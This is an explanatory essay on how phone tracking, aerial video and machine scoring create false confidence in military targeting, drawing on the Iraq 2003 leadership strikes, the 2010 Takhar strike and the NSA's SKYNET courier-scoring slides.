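# False confidence from automated signals intelligence and aerial surveillance in military targeting

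## From a sensor reading to a decision to strike

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and matching a weapon to it. Armed forces now do much of this from a distance. They intercept phone and radio signals, film the ground from drones, photograph it from satellites, use software to pick out vehicles and buildings in the images, and store the results in databases of possible targets. A commander may approve a strike on a person whom nobody on the commander's side has seen except on a screen.

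These tools give commanders more information, but they can also create false confidence, which is more certainty than the evidence warrants. False confidence is different from error. An officer who judges each of ten buildings 70 percent likely to be a weapons store, and reports them that way, should expect to be wrong about three of them but is not overconfident. Reporting any one of them as confirmed on the same evidence would be false confidence, even if weapons were later found there.

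Signals intelligence is information a force gets by intercepting communications or other electronic emissions, such as phone calls or radar pulses. Often the force has only metadata (the time of a call, the numbers, the location) and no record of what anyone said. Analysts follow a phone or account using a selector, an identifier such as a phone or SIM number. From prolonged watching, they also build a pattern of life, a picture of the routine of a person or place.

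### Who acts at each step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the targeting process for all the US armed services. NATO members have agreed on a separate text, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). The US process has six phases and many lists, and staff often work on several phases at once, but a single target's path through it is fairly easy to follow.

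Suppose a satellite image shows a long, boxy vehicle parked beside a warehouse. It could be a missile support vehicle or just a large civilian van, an ambiguity that Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, uses to show how poor image quality limits what an analyst can conclude. (Loren Voss is an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve. IHL is international humanitarian law, the law on how people may fight wars.)

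The commander of the joint force sets objectives, ranks the types of target by priority and sets criteria for identifying them. The intelligence directorate turns those priorities into tasks for satellites, drones and listening stations, which are always too few to meet demand. Voss points out that commanders' priority questions concern the enemy and rarely cover civilian life, so collectors gather less information about civilians from the start.

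Analysts then work out what the image shows. Ideally they look for a second kind of evidence, such as radar emissions from the same coordinates. If they conclude that the vehicle belongs to a missile unit, they or a subordinate command nominate it as a target and open an electronic folder on it. Other staff then add its function, its location and the exact points a weapon should hit. Most people who handle the target after that know it through the folder.

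Two reviews can follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies reassess what the target is and how much uncertainty there is about it. In validation, a board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

Vetting re-examines whether the vehicle is a van, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional. A commander asks for it when a target seems at high risk of being mischaracterised or might serve both civilian and military purposes, because the agencies lack the capacity to vet every target. This is a reasonable way to use scarce analysts, but it makes the check depend on someone already having doubts, which a falsely confident staff does not have.

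Next, a specialist called a weaponeer works out which weapon would have the desired effect, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the incidental harm to civilians and their property. Military lawyers advise the commander and staff. The commander approves, amends or rejects a prioritised list of targets. If the expected collateral damage passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the defence secretary or the president. Operations staff issue the orders, and an aircrew, drone crew or missile unit carries out the strike. Afterwards, the military checks what it hit and with what effect, a step called battle damage assessment.

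Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* describes much the same division of labour in current American operations, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). (CENTCOM, US Central Command, is running the American side of the war with Iran.) The pace, however, is new. Staff now do much of the work in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for the US military, which combines intelligence feeds and helps to select and manage targets. Policy still requires humans to select every target, but a user can now use one interface to click on a vehicle that software has marked with a yellow box, compare the aircraft and missiles within reach, and order the strike.

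That description comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The explainer reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. It also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. These figures measure output and don't show how many of the targets were correctly identified. A cell one-hundredth the size also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

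### Planned and fleeting targets

The full route, which the military calls deliberate targeting, suits a target that will stay in place, such as a bridge or a headquarters. Staff know in advance that the target exists, build the folder, and either schedule the attack or hold it ready until the commander wants it.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, such as a launcher rolling out of a shed or a wanted man's phone coming back on. Crews and operations centres then run a compressed sequence that the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They detect something, establish its position and identity, keep watching it, choose a weapon and get approval, strike, and check the result. If they lose track of it, they will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

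The same general standards apply to both kinds of target, but the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that staff may not describe a fleeting target in as much detail before the strike. When a single aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, coordination and approval can also shrink a great deal.

Planned targets also carry a risk of error. A fleeting target gets only a hurried look, but the information is at least recent, while a thick folder on a planned target can rely on a key fact that is years old. Defense One reports that outdated information of this kind was apparently behind the American missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

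### Five questions

Voss lists the questions that a commander should press intelligence staff to answer before a strike, from what the target does for the enemy to how certain the analyst is and why. For judging a surveillance tool, it helps to separate five:

1. Is something there?
2. Where exactly is it?
3. Who or what is it?
4. Is it a lawful target now?
5. Which civilians are nearby?

Answering one of these questions well usually doesn't help answer the others, though it can feel as if it does. An exact coordinate for the vehicle beside the warehouse is not evidence that the vehicle carries missiles. A warehouse that held rockets last year may hold only flour today. An analyst can be right about the vehicle, the missiles and the coordinate and still not know who is in the building next door.

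Here is how far four common tools go.

| | Phone tracking | Aerial video | Image recognition | Target database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is something there? | Yes, a device, while it is on | Yes, within the camera's view | Often, for the kinds of object it can recognise | Only as of the last check |
| Where exactly? | The device's position, more or less precisely | Yes, with good position data | Yes, if the image has good position data | Yes for fixed sites; moving targets go stale |
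| Who or what? | Which device, not who holds it | Often the type of object, seldom a person's identity | A type of object, sometimes the wrong one | Whatever an analyst last recorded |
| Lawful target now? | No | No, though it can show current activity | No | No; it holds an earlier judgement |
| Which civilians are nearby? | No | Some of those outdoors and in view | A count of visible people, not their status | Known protected sites, if the list is current |

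Sensors supply some of the facts, but a human has to judge whether a target is lawful, because that depends on what a person is doing or what an object is for at a particular moment.

Phone tracking has the widest gap between how well it locates a device and how well it identifies the person carrying it. In a glossary of leaked documents on the US drone campaign of the early 2010s, The Intercept reported that most strikes targeted phones, using the SIM card's location as a proxy for the person. That location can be accurate even when the wrong person has the phone.

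Aerial video answers more questions about a target than signals intelligence does, which makes its gaps easier to forget. Krebs (2023), in *Above the law*, examined four US and Israeli operations in which forces relying on aerial images attacked civilians by mistake. Krebs, a law professor, argues that the video's benefits mask its blind spots. The picture may lack colour or sound, it shows nothing outside the frame, and the people deciding often don't know what they are missing. Krebs does not claim that commanders would decide better without the video.

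The military term "positive identification" spans two of the questions. It means the judgement, to a required level of certainty, that a person or object is a lawful target. In the American sequence for fleeting targets, however, crews reach positive identification at the fix step, from observable characteristics such as appearance or electronic emissions, and operations staff check the target against the law only later, at the target step. Someone who hears a crew report positive identification could therefore easily assume that the legal check is already done.

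### Errors, base rates and calibration

Any method of identifying targets makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person or object wrongly flagged as a target, such as a civilian van recorded in the missile file. A false negative is a real target that the method misses. Staff can make a method flag things more readily, which reduces false negatives but adds false positives, or make it more cautious, which does the reverse. Both kinds of mistake are dangerous, since a launcher that analysts mistake for a van can still be used to kill people.

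How many flags will be false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything searched. When software searches a missile base for launchers, most of its flags will be right, because a large share of the long, boxy vehicles there are military. On a city's ring road, nearly all such vehicles are delivery vans, so the same software will flag many more vans than launchers, even if it rarely errs on any one van. Someone who knows only that the software "rarely errs" therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be right.

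Calibration is the match between how confident a system or person is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated analyst gives each of a hundred statements a 90 percent chance of being true, about ninety of them should be true. Measuring calibration requires a long series of judgements with known answers, so a single strike is not enough. Such a series is seldom available in war.

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four military colleges. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. When they put the chance at 90 percent, the statement was true a little under 60 percent of the time. They were also more prone to believing false statements than to rejecting true ones. Statements they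 rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time, which is a large error but smaller than the one at 90 percent.

The survey respondents answered quickly, and officials presumably take more care over a strike. Earlier research is also mixed, with Canadian intelligence analysts underconfident in one set of 1,514 forecasts. But people in an operations centre chasing a fleeting target have little time for anything except intuition, and the survey is good evidence of what those intuitions are like.

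Some certainty also comes from wording. Under US intelligence standards, an analyst may call something "likely" when the chance is 55 percent. Commanders instead use the phrase "reasonably certain", and Voss finds little discussion between the two groups of how an analyst's assessment becomes a commander's certainty. Voss also describes a "best guess" habit, drawing on Richards Heuer's work on the psychology of intelligence analysis. People find it hard to keep several uncertain probabilities in mind at once, so analysts tend to either accept a doubtful report completely or reject it. Once they accept it, later judgements based on it no longer reflect the doubt.

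### The basic legal duties

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only fighters and military objects. This rule binds every state. The law permits some harm to civilians near a lawful target, but only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

A 1977 treaty that most states, though not the United States, have ratified requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as a civilian. A similar rule applies when there is doubt about houses, schools and places of worship. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

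Commanders are allowed to decide based on the information they have at the time, and lawyers disagree about how certain they must be. But according to the 1987 commentary on the treaty, which Voss quotes, commanders who have even slight doubt must call for additional information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. They will do so only if they know about the analyst's doubt, and Voss expects that in a large war many such requests would go unmet for lack of collection assets.

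## Tracking phones: where a device is and who is holding it

A force that targets someone through a phone needs to know where the phone is, whose it is and who has it at that moment.

There are two main ways to estimate a phone's position. The first is to intercept the coordinates that many phones calculate from the arrival times of signals from several navigation satellites. The second is to measure the phone's own transmissions from several points. The direction or delay of the signal at each point puts the phone somewhere along a line, and the phone should be near where the lines cross. The network's masts can take these measurements, or a single aircraft can take them at successive points on its route. The Intercept reported that American drones could carry a simulated cell tower, which forced a target's phone to connect to it and so gave operators a signal to measure.

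Both methods estimate a location with a margin of error, so the result is a circle or an ellipse on the map, even if a screen shows a dot. When that area is much larger than the targeted building, a strike risks a location error. An identity error can occur if analysts tie the phone to the wrong name, for instance by misreading who was calling whom, or if they identify the owner correctly but he has lent the phone to someone else, such as a brother.

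If the possible mistakes are unrelated, an analyst who is 90 percent sure of a phone's position, 90 percent sure of the name and 90 percent sure of who is carrying it should be only about 73 percent sure of all three.

### Iraq, 2003: precise bombs, imprecise coordinates

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the United States launched fifty air strikes at Iraqi leaders and killed none of them, according to *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of the Human Rights Watch report *Off Target*. Human Rights Watch researchers went to Iraq soon after the fighting, examined craters and hospital records, and interviewed survivors and, later, US officials. They studied four of the strikes in detail and found that those four had killed 42 civilians.

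| Place | Intended target | Reported basis for the strike | Civilians killed | What became of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura farm, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | A human source of the CIA | 1 | Gave a television interview days later |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid ("Chemical Ali") | Human sources, at least as a check | 17 | Captured in August |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein and perhaps his sons | Satellite phone intercept, plus a human source | 18 | Captured in December |
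| Al-Karrada, Baghdad | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | Probably a satellite phone intercept | 6 | Captured about a week later |

The strike in al-Mansur is the clearest case of phone-based targeting. On 7 April, US intelligence reportedly intercepted a call on a Thuraya satellite phone, a type widely used in the region, and concluded that Saddam Hussein was at a meeting in the district. A B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on a house there 45 minutes after the first report arrived. The flight took about 12 of those minutes, which left little time to interpret the intercept, plan the attack and get approval. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that time pressure had kept staff from adequately estimating the likely harm to civilians.

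Thuraya's manufacturer gave the phone's position as accurate to within 100 metres. A circle with that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, enough for about 78 houses if each house and its garden take up 400 square metres. The bombs had a published accuracy of 13 metres, meaning half should land within 13 metres of the aim point. A circle with that radius covers about 530 square metres, not much more than one plot. The crew could therefore put a bomb on almost any house they chose, but they couldn't identify the right house from the phone's coordinate.

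If the caller was equally likely to be anywhere in the large circle, the house at its centre had a 1 in 78 chance of being the right one. That is probably too low, since position errors tend to cluster towards the middle. But even if the errors follow a bell curve with 95 percent of readings inside 100 metres, the central plot would contain the phone only about 4 percent of the time. A Thuraya phone also needs a clear view of the sky, so the caller had to be outdoors. Even an exact position in the street would not have shown which building the caller had come from.

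The choice of house therefore had to depend on other information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, the Pentagon said that other sources backed up the phone signals. In al-Mansur the other source was reportedly a human informant, who turned out to be wrong. The informant behind the al-Dura strike was also wrong, and the military later acknowledged that the bunker it had attacked did not exist. Satellite images and other intercepts apparently gave little useful information about where leaders were.

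The informants added little, apparently because they were unreliable, though Human Rights Watch could not see the intelligence and mostly infers this from the results. A relative of the family killed in al-Karrada suspected that a rival had lied to the Americans. Iraqi leaders may also have planted false trails, since they could easily have known that the United States tracked Thuraya phones. CENTCOM announced on 3 April, four days before the al-Mansur strike, that its own troops had stopped using the phones for fear that the service was compromised.

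More generally, a second source helps only if it would probably have reported something different had the target been absent. Suppose staff see a 20 percent chance that a leader is in a house, and their informant says yes 80 percent of the time when leaders are present and 60 percent when they aren't. If the informant says yes, the staff can tell their commander that two sources agree, but the chance has risen only to 25 percent.

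The fifty failures reflect the whole method of combining intercepts, informants and great haste, so they are not a clean measure of phone tracking alone. Human Rights Watch ties only some of the strikes to intercepts, and a leader who left ten minutes before the bombs fell would afterwards look much like one who had never been there.

Staff could have noticed this much earlier if they had known the result of each strike. If one strike in five had been killing its target, a run of twenty failures would have had only about a 1 percent chance. But battle damage assessment mostly could not supply those results. A senior CENTCOM official called the process "broken" because it couldn't keep pace with the battlefield. An assessment can also confirm that a bomb hit its aim point without showing that the aim point was right. After the al-Mansur strike, Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint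 Staff said that the military had "essentially a hole in the ground" where it had wanted one, and no firm assessment of who had been there.

Officials made optimistic claims when they lacked information about the results. The British initially reported that al-Majid had died in Basra. In May, Vice President Dick Cheney said he thought the al-Mansur strike had killed Saddam Hussein. One military leader defended the strikes as a demonstration of American resolve, which they could be even if they missed. Officials had made similar claims before the Iraq war. After a strike in Afghanistan in November 2001, a Pentagon spokesperson called the building "a good target" and added, "We don't have names."

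The military did measure speed, and praised the 45 minutes in al-Mansur. An Air Force study of similar strikes in Afghanistan, finished in August 2003, found no mechanism for measuring how well the process performed. (How mistakes escape the count in other wars is a larger subject, taken up later.)

The same air forces did far better against preplanned fixed targets. Human Rights Watch's *Summary and Recommendations* concludes that these strikes apparently caused few civilian casualties, and the organisation found that the review of expected harm had mostly worked well. Staff estimated that harm months before the war. They began the review of high-risk targets with more than 11,000 aim points, dropped many and changed the plan for others. CENTCOM briefed President Bush on the two dozen or so targets that worried it most, and aircraft hit twenty of them.

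Time explains much of the difference between planned and hurried strikes, though buildings such as ministries are also easier to find than fugitives. The weapons don't explain it, since guided bombs were common throughout the air war and both kinds of strike used the same computer model to estimate harm. Human Rights Watch recommended that the United States never strike on satellite phone intercepts alone, and that it attack in densely populated areas only on highly reliable intelligence. It suggested armed drones, whose cameras let operators see the target, as a possible alternative.

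Positioning has improved since then. A current smartphone under open sky can often fix its location to within about five metres, and a circle of that radius covers less than a quarter of a 400-square-metre plot. This accuracy would have helped in al-Mansur, but it doesn't help a force that has linked the phone to the wrong person.

### Takhar, 2010: an accurate strike on the wrong man

On 2 September 2010, an F-16 dropped two bombs on six vehicles travelling through a gorge in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, and a helicopter gunship then attacked them. KPBS (2011) reported eight deaths, and NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) reported ten. ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy "shadow governor" in the province. Local people said that the dead were election workers, and that the most prominent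 was Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning for a nephew's seat in parliament.

US officials agreed that they had killed the man known as Zabet Amanullah, but said the name was an alias of Amin's. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, interviewed survivors, police and Afghan officials, as well as senior officers of the Special Forces unit that carried out the attack. In *The Takhar attack* (2011), she concluded that Amin and Amanullah were two different people.

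emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) reproduces passages in which the officers told Clark how the identification came about. Information from a detainee in US custody led analysts to the detainee's relative, Muhammad Amin. They monitored phones to map a cluster of suspected insurgents around him. Amin had called a number in Kabul, and analysts came to believe that he then acquired the SIM card for that number, started using it and began calling himself Zabet Amanullah, so they began tracking the Kabul phone.

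If Clark is right, the decisive mistake was that analysts treated the two people on a call as one person, and everything after it could have been accurate. The alias also made the error hard to discover. When the man on the phone gave his name as Amanullah, the name fitted the theory. His living openly in Kabul fitted too, because US officials believed that he led a double life, as they told the Frontline documentary *Kill/Capture* (Grey and Edge, 2011).

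Clark said that any local official in Takhar could have confirmed that Amanullah and Amin were different men, but the analysts never looked into Amanullah's biography. The governor of Takhar told NPR that Amanullah was not an insurgent. Amanullah had fought the Soviet occupation, been active under the Taliban government and stayed in contact with some current Taliban fighters, which would explain why his number appeared in Amin's calls. Clark reports that he had laid down his arms in 2001. He had also worked in human rights, survived three spells of imprisonment and torture, and often appeared in the media.

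When Clark pressed the Special Forces officers about the existence of a real Zabet Amanullah, they said they had been targeting the telephones, not tracking a name. They called the technical evidence irrefutable. It may well have proved that the phone was in the car, but it did not establish who was holding it.

The public defence of the strike was just as firm. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010), issued ten days after the attack, called it "selective, surgical and legitimate", though the assessment team could not rule out civilian casualties. The team, which included people from the Afghan interior and defence ministries, reviewed the aircraft's video and saw no campaign material on the outside of the vehicle. Its leader, an Italian general, asked why an election official or candidate had been travelling with a known terrorist. He treated the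 campaigners' presence as a reason to doubt them, though it might have raised doubts about the target.

General David Petraeus, who commanded ISAF, went further in a January 2011 interview, published in *General David Petraeus* (Bailey, 2011). Asked why the military thought it had the right man, he replied that "we didn't think" but "we knew". He cited days of constant aerial surveillance, which the military calls the unblinking eye, and said other intelligence had confirmed the identification. A NATO spokesman told NPR that the force had tracked the man for nearly six months and that intelligence after the strike had confirmed Amin's death. The military said it had further proof but couldn't release it without exposing its methods.

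That secret evidence may be better than what officials described in public, which was weak on the one point in dispute, whether the man was Muhammad Amin. Days of video can show that the man who gets into the car is the one who carries the phone, but not what his name is. A US official told Grey and Edge that insurgents themselves had said the strike killed its target, but ISAF had by then announced Amin's death, and the insurgents could have been repeating the announcement.

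However, Michael Semple, a former UN official and Taliban specialist, found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him there in early 2011. Amin said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike. According to the Afghanistan Analysts Network, quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), Clark checked Amin's account of himself against the biographical details the Special Forces had given her and against what two other independent sources said about him. This makes Clark's conclusion the much better supported of the two on the public evidence. President Karzai's chief of staff also called the strike a mistake.

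Petraeus said that well over half of such operations by the main special operations unit caught or killed the person they were after. He preferred capture because prisoners can be questioned. Although a raid can also do serious harm, capture gives soldiers a chance to find out whom they have. In a scene in *Kill/Capture*, American troops raid a compound in Khost province on bad intelligence and find a tribal elder at home instead of the Taliban commander they want. They take the elder away, to his fury, and release him without charge a few hours later.

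### Yemen and Somalia: little data and few people to ask

Clark could test the Takhar identification because he could interview many people, eventually including the man who had supposedly been killed. American forces had far fewer such opportunities in Yemen and Somalia. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* describes a leaked study by a Pentagon surveillance task force, covering operations there between January 2011 and the summer of 2012. Signals intelligence made up more than half of the intelligence on targets, although the documents describe it as inferior to other kinds. Much of it came from foreign governments, which have their own enemies. After a strike in Yemen killed a local governor, one US official said, "We think we got played." The Yemeni government disputed that account.

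Phone data was also scarce in Somalia and Yemen. Analysts received about 8,900 reports from mobile phones a month in Afghanistan, against 160 in Somalia and 50 in Yemen. Aircraft flew some 500 kilometres from their base in Djibouti to most targets in Yemen, and sometimes more than 1,000 to those in Somalia, so they could spend half their flight time getting there and back. There were too few aircraft to watch every target continuously. The military called the gaps in coverage "blinks", and a phone can easily change hands during one.

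Analysts tried to check who was carrying a phone by locating it and then studying video for distinguishing physical features. A British document on Afghanistan, also leaked, describes watching a building, following people who leave it and seeing whether the phone's signal moves with them. Clothing and gait could help confirm the match. These checks are a sensible guard against hitting someone who has borrowed the phone or is standing near it, but they would not have saved Amanullah, who by Clark's account was carrying his own.

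Checks after a strike had the same limit. Drones stayed overhead to film the result and determine whether the phone had gone dead. According to The Intercept, operators called a silenced phone a "touchdown" and the death of the intended person a "jackpot". Michael Flynn, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, told The Intercept that signals intelligence is easy to fool and needs confirmation from other kinds of intelligence, "because what you really intercepted was the phone."

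The leaked study gives no rate for identity errors, and it treats bad intelligence mainly as a cause of inefficiency. The evidence that such errors were common comes from people who say they saw them. The source of the leak, quoted by VICE, called the number of wrongly attributed selectors "stunning" and described cases in which analysts learned months or years later that they had been following the phone of a target's mother. Christine Fair, a security scholar at Georgetown University, told VICE about a meeting on a planned killing at which two parties, each sure it had identified the right man, discovered the mistake because both had brought photographs and these showed different people.

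A commentary in Lawfare stressed that the programme had too little signals intelligence and too many gaps in surveillance. This reading of the documents is compatible with the view that the programme relied too much on phones, since a file can consist mostly of phone data and still contain little of it. But the two readings suggest different remedies. The Pentagon study asked for more aircraft, and also for more captures by local partner forces, because three quarters of the operations were strikes, which left few prisoners to question and few documents to read. Fair wanted more people on the ground to confirm what the machines picked up. More aircraft would shorten the gaps in surveillance, but finding out that a phone belongs to someone's mother will usually require a person who knows the family.

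## Scoring people from phone records when real targets are rare

In Takhar, analysts started with a name and looked for the matching phone. With software, an intelligence agency can instead collect the call records of a whole country, score every phone on how closely its use resembles that of known suspects, and then investigate the people behind the highest scores. This can turn up suspects whom nobody has named yet, but the base rate, the share of real targets in the population, is tiny.

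The best-documented system of this kind is SKYNET, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence. The Intercept (2015) published two slide presentations about it from the documents Edward Snowden leaked. The main one, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes analysts' attempt to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had good reason to try, because a year earlier the United States had found Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier, partly through the courier's call patterns.

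### How SKYNET scored a phone

The NSA worked from call records, which it acquired in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies. Software turned them into features, which are numbers describing how someone uses a phone. The NSA's second *SKYNET* presentation (published in 2015) lists many of the habits that interested analysts. Some concern travel, such as overnight trips, airport visits and regular journeys between Peshawar and Lahore. Others concern the phone itself, including whether it only receives calls and how often its owner switches it off or changes the SIM card or handset.

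The courier analysts worked with 80 features. They were looking for different people who used phones in similar ways, and they deliberately ignored who had called whom, so a courier who never rang a known suspect could still come up. They searched every selector that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all. (That is a count of phones and SIM cards, so it includes some people more than once.)

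They had seven example phones that they believed belonged to couriers. They first averaged these examples into one typical courier profile and measured how close every other phone came to it. This worked badly because a threshold loose enough to catch half the couriers also caught 20 percent of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million across Pakistan.

They then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a phone connected to more than forty masts in a month and, if so, the next might be whether it made fewer than three calls a day. The software tries many possible questions and keeps those that best separate the example couriers' phones from the others. A single tree tends to pick up coincidences in its examples, such as the couriers all having travelled on a Tuesday.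 A random forest therefore grows many trees, each from a different random part of the data, and combines their votes. The share of trees that vote "courier" can serve as the phone's score.

The analysts tested the forest by training it on six of the seven courier phones and 100,000 phones drawn at random, then checking how it scored the seventh. They repeated this until each courier phone had been left out once. At the threshold where the forest missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. After the analysts added more example phones, the false alarm rate at the same miss rate fell to 0.008 percent, or one phone in 12,500.

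### What the false alarm rate means for 55 million phones

A false alarm rate of 0.18 percent implies about 99,000 false flags among 55 million phones. The better rate, 0.008 percent, implies about 4,400.

The share of flags on such a list that are right, called the positive predictive value, depends on how many couriers there were, and the slides give no estimate. If there were 100, the better forest would find 50 of them and flag 4,400 other phones, so about 1.1 percent of its flags would be right. If there were 1,000, it would find 500, and about 10 percent of its flags would be right.

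| Couriers (assumed) | Couriers found | Flags that are right, at a 0.18% false alarm rate | Flags that are right, at a 0.008% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

The general formula is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,(1-m)}{b\,(1-m) + (1-b)\,f}$$

where *b* is the base rate, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The top line is the share of all phones that are couriers' phones and get a flag. The bottom line adds the share that are other people's phones and get one anyway.

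A false alarm rate of 0.008 percent means that 0.008 percent of ordinary phones are flagged. With 100 couriers, almost 99 percent of the flagged phones would be ordinary. People can easily misread the rate as meaning that a flagged phone is 99.992 percent certain to be a courier's.

The forest can still help an analyst decide which phones to examine next. With 100 couriers, a phone picked at random has a 1 in 550,000 chance of being a courier's. A phone flagged by the better forest has about a 1 in 89 chance, which is more than 6,000 times higher. But anyone who treats the flag as an identification will be wrong about 88 times out of 89.

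With the same 100 couriers and the same miss rate, 90 percent of the flags would be right only if the random forest wrongly flagged no more than five or six phones in the whole country, or about one in ten million. A test on 100,000 phones is too small to measure a rate that low. It would most likely produce no false flags even if the true rate were ten times higher.

### Weak points in the test

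This arithmetic treats the measured rates as accurate, but they are uncertain because they come from small counts. A rate of 0.008 percent among 100,000 phones is eight phones, and chance variation in a count of eight means the figure for Pakistan could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The threshold is even less certain. Missing "half" of seven couriers puts the cut-off at or near the middle courier's score, so the published rate depends heavily on how typical that one phone was.

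The forest with extra examples had a false alarm rate more than twenty times better than the first forest's, but it did worse on another measure in the same slides, the mean reciprocal rank. To calculate this, the analysts ranked each courier phone among the test phones, divided one by its rank, and averaged the results. A perfect ranking would score close to 1. The first forest scored 1/9.9, and the forest with extra examples scored 1/14. With seven couriers, either change could be partly luck. The closing slide pairs the new forest's false alarm rate with the old forest's mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10.

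Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeats a harsher criticism from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who said that if the agency had tested the model on the same records it used for training, its assessment of the fit was worthless. According to the slides, the analysts held out each courier, so this criticism doesn't apply to the couriers. It is unclear from the slides whether the random phones in the test were also in the training data. If they were, the forest had already learned to treat those phones as harmless, and it would flag phones outside the training data more often than the test suggests.

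The analysts also assumed that every phone in their random sample belonged to someone innocent. This probably caused little error here, because with 100 couriers' phones among 55 million, a random sample of 100,000 would usually contain none.

The larger problem with a random sample is that it gives only the average chance of being flagged. That chance is almost zero for a farmer who never leaves his district, but much higher for a lorry driver, cloth trader or reporter who regularly travels the couriers' routes, and these travellers will be at the top of the analyst's list.

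Seven examples are also few to learn from, and all came from phones the agency had already found. Couriers who are more careful may use phones quite differently, so the true miss rate could be well above half.

The analysts tried to get more examples from Anchory, a store of intelligence reports. They searched for reports from one NSA office that contained the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report could belong to a courier, a courier's relative, or someone an analyst wrongly suspected. By keeping only the numbers with interesting travel patterns, the analysts also built their existing idea of a courier into the examples.

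Finally, the analysts ran the forests on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the 500 top-scoring phones were "tasked", meaning already under surveillance. Picking 500 phones at random would have given 0.64 on average. The first forest's top 500 included 5 tasked phones, and the top 500 from the forest with extra examples included 21, which the analysts took as a sign that they were on the right track.

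This result shows that the forest could find phones like those the agency was already interested in, but it is much weaker evidence that the forest could find couriers. The tasked phones visible on the slide reportedly included some linked to the Taliban, some belonging to members of Pakistan's spy agency, and one labelled only "Sikh Extremist". The extra examples came from the agency's own reports, so training on them would increase the overlap with its surveillance list. Some of the 21 may even have been training examples, since there is no statement in the slides that the analysts removed those.

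The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not tasked, and the analysts wrote that they had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". Tasked phones counted as confirmation and untasked ones as possible discoveries, so no flag could count as a mistake. To find the positive predictive value, the analysts would have had to investigate the owners of randomly chosen flagged phones by other means and count how many were couriers. The slides include no such check. The analysts did call their results preliminary and wrote that much remained to do.

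### How Ahmad Zaidan came up

One slide lists Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and had interviewed bin Laden several times and received some of his taped messages. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as working for Al Jazeera.

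The random forest did not produce the membership label. The slide also shows a number from the government's terrorist watch list, so officials apparently had a file on Zaidan before SKYNET scored his phone. The Intercept found no explanation for the label in the presentation, and the NSA declined to give one. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015) objected that the agency had treated ordinary newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

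Letters from bin Laden's compound fit Zaidan's account. In one, bin Laden discussed how to influence a documentary that Zaidan was planning and said he did not want his family interviewed, which is how someone deals with a journalist. He also worried that someone might follow Zaidan to a meeting. This suggests a plausible reason for the NSA to watch Zaidan's phone, since a reporter who meets al-Qaeda's leaders could lead the agency to them, but it does not justify calling him a member of the group.

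A reporter's travel and contacts could have produced both the high score and the watch-list entry on the slide, though to an analyst the two would have seemed to confirm each other. As with the informants in Baghdad, a second indication adds little if an innocent man would probably have triggered it too.

The slides don't show a score leading directly to a strike. In the second presentation, analysts take the flagged phones, study the owners' routes, check who was at the destination when they arrived, and decide which cases need more work. Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had offered only speculation to connect SKYNET's list to the kill list.

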